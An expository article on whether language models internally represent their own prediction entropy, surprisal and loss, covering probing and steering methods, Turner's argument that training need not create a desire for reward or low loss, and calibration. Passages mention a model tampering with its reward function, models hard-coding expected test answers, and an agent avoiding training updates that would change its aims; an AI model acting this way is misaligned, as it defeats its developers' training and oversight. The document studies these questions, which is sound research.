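# Evidence that language models internally represent their own prediction uncertainty and error

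## Loss, entropy and surprisal in a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text to reduce the loss, a penalty that is larger when the network gave less probability to what actually came next. Experiments can test whether a trained network's internal activity also carries information about how large the loss is likely to be or has just been. The answer matters in AI safety because one argument that training cannot give a model a desire for low loss depends on the premise that the model does not represent its loss. Testing that premise requires distinguishing the loss from entropy and surprisal, which have nearly the same formula but become available at different times.

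### Next-token training

Models read text as tokens, which are mostly words and fragments of words. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use widely, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Phuong and Hutter (2022) give short pseudocode for the training procedure in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*.

The training program takes a sequence of tokens from the dataset and runs the network on it. This run, the forward pass, returns one probability distribution per position. The distribution at position $t$ covers the candidates for token $t+1$ and depends only on tokens 1 to $t$, because a mask inside the network blocks everything later. The program then looks up the probability that the network gave to the token the dataset really has next, takes the negative logarithm, and adds up the results over positions:

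$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, often billions of numbers. The last quantity the program computes is the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next sequence.

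The forward pass depends only on the tokens and the weights. The training program computes the loss only after the forward pass has finished, then uses it to update the weights. This makes the network slightly different on the next sequence, but its input contains no record of how well it predicted the last one.

During this stage the context always comes from the data, an arrangement known as teacher forcing (see the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). At every position after the first, the context therefore includes the correct answer to the previous prediction, even if the network gave a wrong token a probability of 0.9. A network that has gone through only this stage is called a base model. Companies usually train it further, on example dialogues and with rewards for good answers, to produce a post-trained model.

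The loss at a position scores only the prediction made there, but its gradient also shapes computation at earlier positions, because later positions can read what earlier ones computed. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured this effect by blocking the gradients from later losses to earlier positions, which they call myopic training. In their artificial task, the right answer sometimes required the sum of a nonlinear function over the ten preceding inputs. Ordinary two-layer networks learned to compute the function at each input in advance. In one setting their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero. On natural text, they found much less advance computation in small models like GPT-2, though it was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. Next-token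 training can thus, at least in principle, produce a signal at one position that is useful only at later ones, and a record of how uncertain a prediction was could be such a signal.

### One prediction, worked through

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the", and the network gives probability 0.5 to "tea", 0.25 to "milk", 0.25 to "wine" and almost none to the rest of the vocabulary. If "tea" follows, the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69 nats. If "milk" or "wine" follows, it is $-\ln 0.25$, or 1.39 nats. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The loss would be 0 for a token with probability 1 and 4.6 nats for a token with probability 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

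Entropy is the average of these possible losses, weighted by the network's own probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v = 0.5 \times 0.69 + 0.25 \times 1.39 + 0.25 \times 1.39 = 1.04 \text{ nats}$$

This sum does not depend on which token actually comes next. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the entropy of a predicted distribution as the predictor's own estimate of the loss it will incur. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a median entropy of 1.74 nats when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, read ordinary web text. That is about as uncertain as an even choice between five or six tokens.

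Entropy is an estimate of the average loss, so the actual loss on this one token will be 0.35 nats below or above 1.04. Even as an estimate of the average, entropy is reliable only if the model's probabilities match how often each token actually occurs, which is a question of calibration. If "tea" turned up in just 20% of such contexts, and "milk" and "wine" in 40% each, the average loss would be 1.25 nats while the entropy stayed at 1.04. When a model generates its own text, called on-policy text, by sampling from its unaltered distribution, each token occurs with exactly the probability the model gave it. The expected surprisal therefore equals the entropy, as G. and Lindsey point out.

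Surprisal is the loss on a token that is already in the model's input. For "tea", it is 0.69 nats, the same number that the training program would compute as the loss. To represent surprisal internally, the model would have to compute it itself, after "tea" enters the input.

| Quantity | Value in the example | When the network could compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.04 nats | At the position that makes the prediction, before the next token |
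| Surprisal | 0.69 or 1.39 nats | One position later, with the token in the input |
| Training loss | Same as the surprisal | Never an input; the training program computes it after the forward pass |

Training processes all the positions of a sequence in parallel, but the mask prevents each position from using later tokens. When people use a finished model, there is usually no loss calculation, though the network could still compute entropy and surprisal. A claim that a model represents its loss must therefore mean that it represents either a forecast of the loss on the next token or a reconstruction of the loss on a token it has just read.

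### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). The list starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes the residual stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds to.

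The components sit in a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the information at one position at a time. The hidden units of the MLP are the neurons of later sections. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

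All the numbers that arise while the network runs, as opposed to its fixed weights, go by the name of activations.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that follow a model's last layer. A final normalization centres the residual stream on zero, divides it by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. A large matrix, the unembedding, turns the result into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

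The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Logits of 0.69, 0 and 0 give the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the example. Doubling the logits changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 and lowers the entropy from 1.04 to 0.87 nats, but "tea" is still the most likely. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes how confident the prediction is without changing the ranking.

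This layout also restricts how a network could compute surprisal. Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below at earlier positions. The top layer's output, which determines the final prediction, goes only to the normalization and the unembedding, so no attention module reads it. At the next position, the network therefore has access only to unfinished versions of its earlier prediction. It must compare one of these with the token that arrived, or recompute how likely that token was. Entropy signals are similarly limited, because any component that acts on one must do so before the distribution is final.

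### Probes, ablation and steering

An internal representation of a quantity is a pattern of activations that carries information about it. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small and preferably linear model that predicts the quantity from the activations. They record activations on many texts and fit the probe to the known value for each record. If the probe predicts well on new text, the information can be decoded from the activations, but if it fails, either the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak.

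A strong probe has the opposite problem, because it may itself compute the quantity from other information in the activations. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the same kind of probe to random labels and checking how much worse it does. The problem is especially serious for entropy because the output distribution is a fixed function of the final residual stream, so a powerful enough probe at that point could recover the entropy of any language model. Success with a simple probe is more informative, particularly well below the top layer.

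Ablation tests whether a component matters by taking it away. Stolfo and colleagues, for example, hold a single neuron at its average value over a sample of text and compare the loss with and without the change. They average the absolute size of the difference, which shows that a neuron matters to the loss but leaves open whether it lowers it; for that one needs the sign. Ablation can also target a direction found by a probe. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the experimenter replaces the activation $h$ with

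$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and watches what happens to the output. If performance drops, the network was using the information, or something tangled up with it. If performance holds, the conclusion is weaker than it looks: a second copy of the information, or another pathway, may have taken over.

In steering, the experimenter picks a direction $v$, often the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text, and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output shifts consistently in the predicted way, that is evidence that the direction influences the output, but poor evidence about the mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can disturb several features at once or work through a different pathway from the one supposed, and that a direction found on one kind of text may have no effect on another.

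A model does not necessarily use a quantity that a probe can decode from it. The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it. In the artificial task of Wu and colleagues, the model computed a function value at each position for use at later positions. A probe could still decode this value from the last hidden state at that position, although the answer there did not depend on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already made the same point about linguistic properties, which networks can encode incidentally even when their task does not require them.

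Recent experiments show that a probe can read information from a model's activations even when that information has little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took a truthfulness probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the activations down into many small features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports an attempt to improve probes by restricting them to directions with a large effect on later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with the probes improved by a median of 118% in Gemma and 17% in Llama. Much of what an ordinary probe picks up is therefore predictive but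 has little effect on later computation. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a linear readout of Gemma's activations could identify whether a past gain or loss had been realised, but pushing the activations along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

G. and Lindsey sorted activations from layer 21 of Llama-3.1-70B by the entropy of the model's current prediction and averaged them within each entropy band. The averages lay in order along a curve, so entropy was easy to decode. Steering the post-trained model towards any point on the curve for its own text barely changed its output entropy, but steering along a separate representation of surprisal did change it. The null result for entropy calls for the same caution as a failed ablation, because the network might use the signal through a route that the steering did not affect, or for something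 other than setting its own confidence.

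## The argument that training cannot create a desire for low loss

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training a system with rewards will probably not make it want reward. If his reasoning also holds for next-token training, a language model should not come to want low loss either. One step in his reasoning is that the network, at least early in training, has no internal representation of the reward. It is less obvious that this is true of the loss, so internal signals of entropy or surprisal bear on whether the argument extends to language models.

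### How reward shapes a network

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring actions more likely. Textbooks often describe the network as trying to maximise reward. Turner thinks this confuses reward's effect on a network with the network's goal. By his test, a "reward optimizer" reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

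His first example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as thinking that seeing friends will be fun, noticing that the pizza shop is close, and deciding to take out a wallet. The person becomes more likely to have these thoughts in similar situations, and none of them is about reward. If the person had instead gone because they expected the pizza to set off their reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that expectation as a motive, and after enough such meals they might care about reward for its own sake.

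In the second example, a human presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that were running at the time, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. Eventually the robot learns that the button causes these updates, but Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in the robot's history has made that a reason for acting. A robot that cares about clearing up trash has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would make it stop clearing up trash.

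As a series of premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward changes a network's weights so that certain kinds of action become more likely in certain kinds of situation.
2. Credit assignment directs these changes mainly at the computations that contributed to the action.
3. The most direct way for a network to become a reward optimizer is therefore to have some computations that already pick actions because of the reward they will bring.
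4. Early in training there are none. The network deals with trash and trash cans, and it has no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the wall behind the can.
5. By the time the network understands how its training works, it has acquired other aims, and these give it reasons to avoid turning into a reward optimizer.
6. So reward will probably not be the main thing the trained network pursues.

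Turner never claimed that the outcome is impossible. He thought that reward could become a secondary aim, and that some people do value it for itself. The argument that training *cannot* create such a desire is stronger. It assumes that the third and fourth steps hold without exception, meaning that credit assignment can strengthen only what is already present and that no representation of reward is present.

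Turner gave up the first half of that in November 2022. He had originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but now said that reward shapes how the network acts in different situations and can create new lines of thought. It must be able to create them, since a network starts out as random numbers and contains no trash detector to reinforce. The part of the original idea that remains, explained in a footnote, is that an update's effect depends on the weights the network already has. Turner thinks it is easier to extend an existing abstraction than to create a new one. For example, an animal that already runs away from wolves needs only a small change to run away from large furry animals in general after a bear frightens it. On this view, the lack of a representation makes a desire harder to learn, but not impossible.

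### From reward to prediction loss

Turner extended the argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, where he describes loss as a chisel that carves patterns of thought into a network. A network need not take on the loss as its goal, just as a sculptor's chisel need not look like the statue. He uses "reward" and "loss" almost interchangeably there, but training on reward differs from training on loss in ways that affect the argument.

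The updates themselves are very similar. Suppose a network gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, and the dataset's next token is $x$. One step of next-token training pushes the logit of each token $v$ by an amount proportional to

$$\mathbb{1}[v = x] - p_v$$

where the first term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. In REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, the network samples a token $a$ from its own distribution and receives a reward $R$, and the push is

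$$R \,\big(\mathbb{1}[v = a] - p_v\big)$$

Next-token training is the same rule with the dataset choosing the token and a reward of 1 every time.

In the earlier example, the network gave "tea" probability 0.5 and "milk" and "wine" 0.25 each. If the text continues with "milk", next-token training pushes "milk" up by 0.75, "tea" down by 0.5 and "wine" down by 0.25. Under REINFORCE, the network would sample "tea" half the time, and if that earned no reward, nothing would change. If the network gave the right token a probability of one in a million, it would need about a million samples, on average, before a reward could raise that probability. The supervised update raises it immediately. Supervised gradients are exact in the sense that they point towards the right answer whether or not the network would ever have sampled it.

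Further down in the network, credit assignment takes the same form in both cases. If a weight $w_{ij}$ carries the activation $a_i$ of one unit to another unit $j$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial w_{ij}} = a_i \,\delta_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to unit $j$. The weight changes only if unit $i$ was active and unit $j$ affected the loss, which is the precise sense in which training works on computations already under way. But the activity of unit $i$ need not have meant anything yet. A unit that responds to a more or less random mixture of inputs also receives a gradient, and many small steps can turn it into a detector for something useful. So the same formula supports both the original idea and Turner's correction to it.

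The first three premises therefore carry over to prediction, though the correction weakens the third. The later premises carry over less well. Premise 5 depends on the network having some influence over its own training. In Turner's example, an agent that has always been rewarded for raspberries can now cross a maze to reach a blueberry, which would bring a far larger reward. If the agent foresees that the blueberry would change what it likes, it can stay out of the maze and avoid that update. A critic answered that an agent with this much foresight would also foresee the larger reward, and would go and get it. A base model cannot steer away from experiences that would change it, because its context always comes from the dataset. It could predict badly on purpose, but the next update would push directly against that. A model's behaviour affects what it learns from only in later training,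 when it learns from text it has generated.

Premise 4 is even less secure. The robot can do its job without estimating how much reward it is about to get. But a predictor's expected loss depends on how uncertain it is, and information about that uncertainty might well help it predict. A network could therefore learn to estimate its own loss because this helps it predict, without having anything like a desire for low loss. Experiments can test whether networks do this.

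### What wanting low loss could mean

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner lists four meanings of "loss": the calculation a computer physically carries out during training, the mathematical function behind it, the goal that a loss function supposedly represents, and whatever an agent cares about when it "cares about achieving low loss". He considers the last ambiguous, because the agent might care about the value stored in the computer's memory or about making predictions that match the labels, which for a language model are the tokens that actually come next.

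An agent of the first kind would be content to predict nonsense if it could overwrite the stored number with a zero, but an agent that cared about matching the labels would gain nothing from overwriting it. The second agent would weigh its errors as the loss function does, so it would value raising the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.02 exactly as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1, because each change lowers the loss by 0.69 nats.

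Ordinary training does almost nothing to make a network care about the stored number. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, explains why with two functions of the weights. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss as the program defines it, and $F(\theta)$ the number stored in memory. They are equal unless running the network corrupts the hardware. The training program applies the rules of calculus to each intended operation, so it computes the gradient of $f$, not $F$. Even if a network happened to corrupt the stored value, training would not systematically make it better at doing so, whereas a trial-and-error method that kept whichever weights produced the lowest stored number would.

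*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an agent that minimises its loss on each prediction from one that maximises its accuracy over the long run. The second might accept a poor prediction now to make later ones easier. A model that writes its own text could do this by steering towards repetitive or formulaic passages. Base training does not directly encourage this, because its text is fixed.

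It is also unclear what low loss means after training, because a new prompt usually has no correct next token to compare the output with. According to *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*, a definition of the objective that refers only to GPT-3's training data leaves its performance undefined on any other prompt. Hubinger and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining an agent that considers what the next token would be if the prompt were in the training set. In ordinary use, then, a model that sought low loss would have to act on an estimate.

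Definitions of wanting also differ on whether a system must represent what it wants. Turner's test for a reward optimizer depends only on a system's choices, and he says a system could pass it without representing reward. OpenAI defines reward-seeking more narrowly, as a model representing whatever grades it and acting on what it believes the grader rewards. Loss-seeking, meaning that a model chooses outputs because it expects them to bring low loss, is closer to OpenAI's definition, since the model needs some estimate of the loss to have that expectation.

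### Lower loss as a reason to expect loss-seeking

An early critic of Turner's argument thought he had too quickly dismissed the simplest explanation, that a model's having lower loss than another is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it. The critic expected a system that understands the world well and picks actions for the reward they will bring to eventually outperform one that merely tries to do the task. The critic also asked why, if Turner was right, GPT-3 ever began to use the meanings of words. At first it must have relied on statistical associations between words, so by Turner's logic it had no computations about meaning for training to strengthen.

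Turner replied that low loss explains why a certain model would be a good solution, but not how training would arrive at it. He drew a comparison with evolution, which selected for passing on genes, yet humans do not spend their lives trying to maximise their number of descendants. The critic objected that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. On GPT-3, Turner pointed out that supervised learning gives exact gradients towards the right output. He also suggested that training tends to create features that help a network make decisions. For example, an agent rewarded for leaving a maze has to tell exits from walls, so its network will come to represent the maze's layout, but it can make these decisions without representing the reward that triggers its updates.

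I think the example of word meanings refutes the claim that training can only strengthen representations that already exist. But Turner's reply still leaves the sensible rule that training creates a representation when it helps the network produce the right output. By that rule, a base model should have no representation of the number in the training computer's memory, but it may well have one of its own uncertainty.

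Wanting low loss is harder to derive from this rule, because for a single prediction it makes no difference to the output. Suppose a network's internal calculations imply probabilities $q$ for the next token, and it considers reporting $p$ instead. Its expected loss would be

$$-\sum_v q_v \ln p_v = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$ and the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if $p = q$ and positive otherwise. In the "tea" example, an honest report has an expected loss of 1.04 nats, and doubling the logits first raises it to 1.10. A model that searched for the report with the lowest expected loss would therefore end up reporting exactly what it already believed. A model that simply reported its beliefs would produce the same output with less computation.

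Two models that give the same outputs on all the training data have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to expect one over the other. A similar problem affects reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that two rival hypotheses, that AIs will pursue reward and that reward instills various habits in them, share a justification, since in both cases the AI would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A preference for low loss could still affect what happens inside the network, for example by directing limited computation to where it would improve accuracy most. Unless it has some such effect, the case for loss-seeking has to rest on something other than the loss.

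### Simplicity as a reason to expect it

Hubinger and colleagues argue from simplicity. They first list what a large language model might be internally, from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent that minimises its cross-entropy loss (the loss on the next token). They then rule out candidates that could not perform well enough at high levels of ability. For example, an agent that cared about a proxy such as grammatical correctness should eventually perform worse than one that cared about prediction itself. The remaining candidates are the loss-minimising agent, a "predictive model of the world", a learner that considers every possible source of its data, and an agent that pursues some unrelated goal while predicting well for strategic reasons.

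To compare these goals, they ask how much information a network that already has a good model of the world would need to specify each one. Any good predictor needs that model, and building it is nearly all the difficulty of predicting text. They argue that specifying the goal of minimising cross-entropy loss should then take very little extra information. A goal such as satisfying human preferences would take much more, because the network would also have to specify what those preferences are. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis partly because it is a simple goal.

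Hubinger and colleagues add that the network also has to specify which stream of data it is predicting, which makes the prediction goal less simple than the bare instruction to minimise the loss. They use the analogy of a camera, because the text in a training set is a view of the world through a particular process of writing, collecting and filtering. That process could continue in many ways in an unfamiliar situation, and the network must settle on one.

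Turner's position in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* is nearly the opposite. He calls it "anti-natural" for a system to care exclusively about the output of a grading procedure, and says that nobody has ever observed it. His main evidence is that people do not care exclusively about activating their own reward circuitry, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade. But people learn by acting, so this evidence tells us little about a network trained only on prediction. Turner is also arguing against exclusive concern with a grade, whereas loss-seeking could be one of several influences on a model's outputs.

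The simplicity argument compares goals, so it applies most naturally to networks that have one. A model that only works out what probably comes next and reports it needs no representation of loss. It appears to be at least as simple as a model that works out the same thing and then minimises its expected loss. Hubinger and colleagues themselves hope that training will produce a predictive model of the world. Their argument makes it plausible that a network could easily learn to aim at prediction, but it does not show that the network would choose its outputs to achieve low loss.

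### Learning from answers that already exist

Byrnes argues that training on existing text gives a network no incentive to influence the world in order to make its guesses come true. When GPT-3 guesses a masked word in its training data, which Byrnes calls postdiction, someone has already written the word, probably years ago, so nothing the network does can change it. He has a low-confidence hunch that a network trained this way may never start to act on the basis of how its own processing affects the outside world.

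The guarantee no longer holds if the model's outputs can influence the data. In one of Byrnes's examples, people secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices and act on them, so shares often rise when the model forecasts a fall. Forecasts of a fall then turn out wrong more often than forecasts of a rise, and further training gradually eliminates them. The model shifts towards self-fulfilling predictions even though no part of it has the goal of influencing the market.

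Hubinger objected that incentives are not the only factor that determines what training produces. Training might produce a model that acts on the world just because it was the simplest one that predicted well. Byrnes answered that a predictor doesn't need to plan actions in the real world, so a model without that ability should be simpler. Hubinger, however, expects the ability to plan to develop alongside abilities that prediction does require, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies.

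The dispute is mostly about effects outside the model. Byrnes accepts that a predictor might search through different ways of processing its data and keep the one it estimates is most likely to succeed, and he considers this harmless. A model could therefore favour computations it expects to be accurate, and in that sense seek low loss, without any desire to influence the world.

### The 2025 revision

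In December 2025 Turner withdrew part of his argument. He had assumed that a system would learn about reward only after it had acquired other aims, much as people come to value friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But companies now apply reinforcement learning to models already trained on text that includes discussions of reward and of AIs that pursue it. Such a model can have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, which could turn those thoughts into a motive. Turner said he had not understood language models well enough in 2022 to see this.

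He now considers reward optimization more likely, for two further reasons. A model might absorb the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and then act on it. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. He would accept as counterevidence only a system that, in varied situations, chose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time and also tried to influence the signal itself. As evidence for his view, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its Claude model step by step towards tampering with its own reward function. Claude tampered with it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

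Turner does not count the many cases of models cheating on their tasks as reward optimization. A model that writes a test's expected answers directly into its code, for instance, satisfies the letter of the task in an unintended way, but it could have various motives for doing so. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely, repeating a pattern from its training text, or treating reward as a means to some other end.

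The revision also applies to loss, though less directly. A large base model's training data includes many explanations of loss functions, so the model almost certainly has the concept well before training ends. But next-token training can strengthen a use of the concept only where it improves predictions, and using ideas from machine learning doesn't help predict most text. The training that companies do afterwards usually rewards good answers rather than low loss. Knowing what "loss" means is also different from having a signal of how large its current loss is, just as a person can understand what blood pressure is without being able to feel their own.

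### How to judge the experiments

Entropy, surprisal, and the general concept of loss, which a model learns from text, might each count as a representation of the model's loss. Four separate questions apply to each of the three, and a positive answer to one question does not settle the next.

| Question | Concept of loss | Advance estimate (entropy) | Record of realised loss (surprisal) |
|---|---|---|---|
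| Is it present? | The model can explain loss and apply the idea to its own training | A simple probe, well below the top layer, predicts the entropy on new text | A simple probe predicts how improbable the model found the latest token, and does better than the token's general rarity would allow |
| Does the model use it? | Changing the concept's internal representation alters outputs on other subjects | Ablation or steering alters this prediction or later ones | Ablation or steering alters later predictions |
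| Does using it lower the loss? | Loss on ordinary text rises without it | Loss rises without it | Loss on later tokens rises without it |
| Does the model choose outputs for its sake? | The model acts on beliefs about what would bring low loss, even at the expense of its task | The model switches to another output when an experimenter changes only the loss it expects | The model acts so as to keep later surprisal low, even at the expense of its task |

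The last two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose a component detects that the context is ambiguous and flattens the output distribution. It represents something close to entropy, the model uses it, and removing it would raise the loss. But the component may just be part of how the model calculates good probabilities, as carrying digits is part of addition. This doesn't require the model to choose an output because it will bring low loss.

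Evidence of such a choice has to come from situations where seeking low loss leads to different outputs than predicting well or doing the task. Predicting a single token from fixed text doesn't qualify, because honest probabilities already have the lowest expected loss. Text that the model writes itself is more promising. For example, a model asked for a surprising story could keep its own surprisal low by writing a dull one. If it did, an experimenter could raise its internal estimate of how hard the dull story would be to predict, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether it still chose the dull story.

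## Calibrated next-token probabilities

A model's entropy predicts its loss well only if its probabilities match how often tokens occur. Base models mostly meet this condition because minimizing the loss favors calibrated probabilities. Calibration is the most obvious evidence that a language model has an estimate of its own loss, but predictors that contain no representation of their loss can be calibrated for the same reason.

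### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort many predictions into bins by the probability the model gave to its top choice, then compare the average probability in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. Plotting accuracy against probability gives a reliability curve, which follows the diagonal if the model is calibrated and runs below it if the model is overconfident. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answers to US medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time. When GPT-3.5 gave its answers a similar probability, they were right only 55% of the time.

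The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the curve into one number. *Thermometer* (2024), a paper on correcting miscalibrated models, defines it as the average distance between a model's confidence and its accuracy at that confidence. With bins, this becomes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 but are right 80% of the time, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is then $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

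A model can have a low ECE without being accurate. For example, a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. The usual ECE also measures calibration only for the top choice. This is a drawback for language models because they generate text by sampling from the whole distribution, so *Full-ECE* (2024) proposes measuring the calibration of every token's probability. Entropy also depends on the whole distribution, so a model with a good ECE could still have an entropy that predicts its loss poorly.

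### Calibration in base models

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where a single token (A, B, C or D) is the entire answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the base model was well calibrated on such questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's calibration histograms for both versions of the model.

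Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple have since extended the result to open-ended questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one token does not measure the model's confidence in the answer. The researchers instead sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, sometimes using another language model. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked whether it matched how often that group's answer was correct.

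They ran more than 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of math problems. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so a small model can get most questions wrong and still have a confidence that matches its success rate. In earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, however, calibration improved with model size.

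### Why log loss produces calibration

A systematic error in confidence always leaves an easy way to lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show this by multiplying the probabilities of all outputs above some threshold by a factor $s$ and rescaling so that everything still sums to one. Take the miscalibrated "tea" example again, with predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and true frequencies of 20%, 40% and 40%. If $s$ applies to "tea" alone, the average loss is

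$$1.25 - 0.2 \ln s + \ln(0.5\,s + 0.5)$$

Its slope at $s = 1$ is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, the gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. Because the slope is positive, shrinking $s$ lowers the loss. The minimum is at $s = 0.25$, where "tea" gets probability 0.2 and the average loss is 1.05 nats. Gradient descent follows such slopes, so it should remove any miscalibration that the network can correct with a simple adjustment.

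A similar calculation connects entropy with loss. Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$, and multiply all the logits in every context by the same number $\beta$. If $x$ is the token that actually comes next, the average loss over the training text is

$$L(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\beta z_x + \ln \sum_v e^{\beta z_v}\Big]$$

Differentiating with respect to $\beta$, and then setting $\beta = 1$ to return to the network as it is, gives

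$$L'(1) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v p_v z_v - z_x\Big]$$

This is the difference between the logit the network would expect if tokens followed its own probabilities and the logit of the token that really came. Now write $\ln Z$ for the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The loss on a token is $\ln Z - z_x$, and the entropy is $\ln Z - \sum_v p_v z_v$. Subtracting one from the other leaves the same expression:

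$$\text{average loss} - \text{average entropy} = L'(1)$$

At an optimum the slope is zero, so the average entropy equals the average loss. In the miscalibrated "tea" example, the loss is 1.25 nats and the entropy is 1.04 nats. The slope is therefore 0.21, so smaller logits would lower the loss.

A transformer can rescale its logits just by multiplying its unembedding matrix by a constant. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general result of this kind for any bounded function of the text. In practice the equality is only approximate, because training stops before the exact optimum and new text differs from the training text.

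None of these steps requires a component that represents the loss. The training program computes the slope, and $\beta$ is the same number in every context. For example, a model could ignore its context and always give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. Its average loss on that text would exactly equal the entropy of its predictions, even though it contains only a list of frequencies.

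Equality between average entropy and average loss is also weak evidence of calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case in which logistic regression, trained to the lowest loss it can reach, is badly miscalibrated. Examples of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and examples of the other between −1 and 3. Where the two overlap, the true chance of either class is one half, but the predicted probability of the second class rises to about 0.8 by the end of the overlap. Because logistic regression can scale its logits freely, these errors cancel out and its average entropy still equals its average loss.

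Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions would lower the loss. Logistic regression can be miscalibrated because it has no way to apply such a function to its own predictions. A deep network could do so with a few extra layers, so they expect a well-trained one to have already made any such improvement. This argument concerns the loss on new data, which may explain why earlier image classifiers were overconfident. Their developers kept training on small datasets to improve accuracy even after the loss on new images had begun to rise, whereas developers of language models generally stop before that happens.

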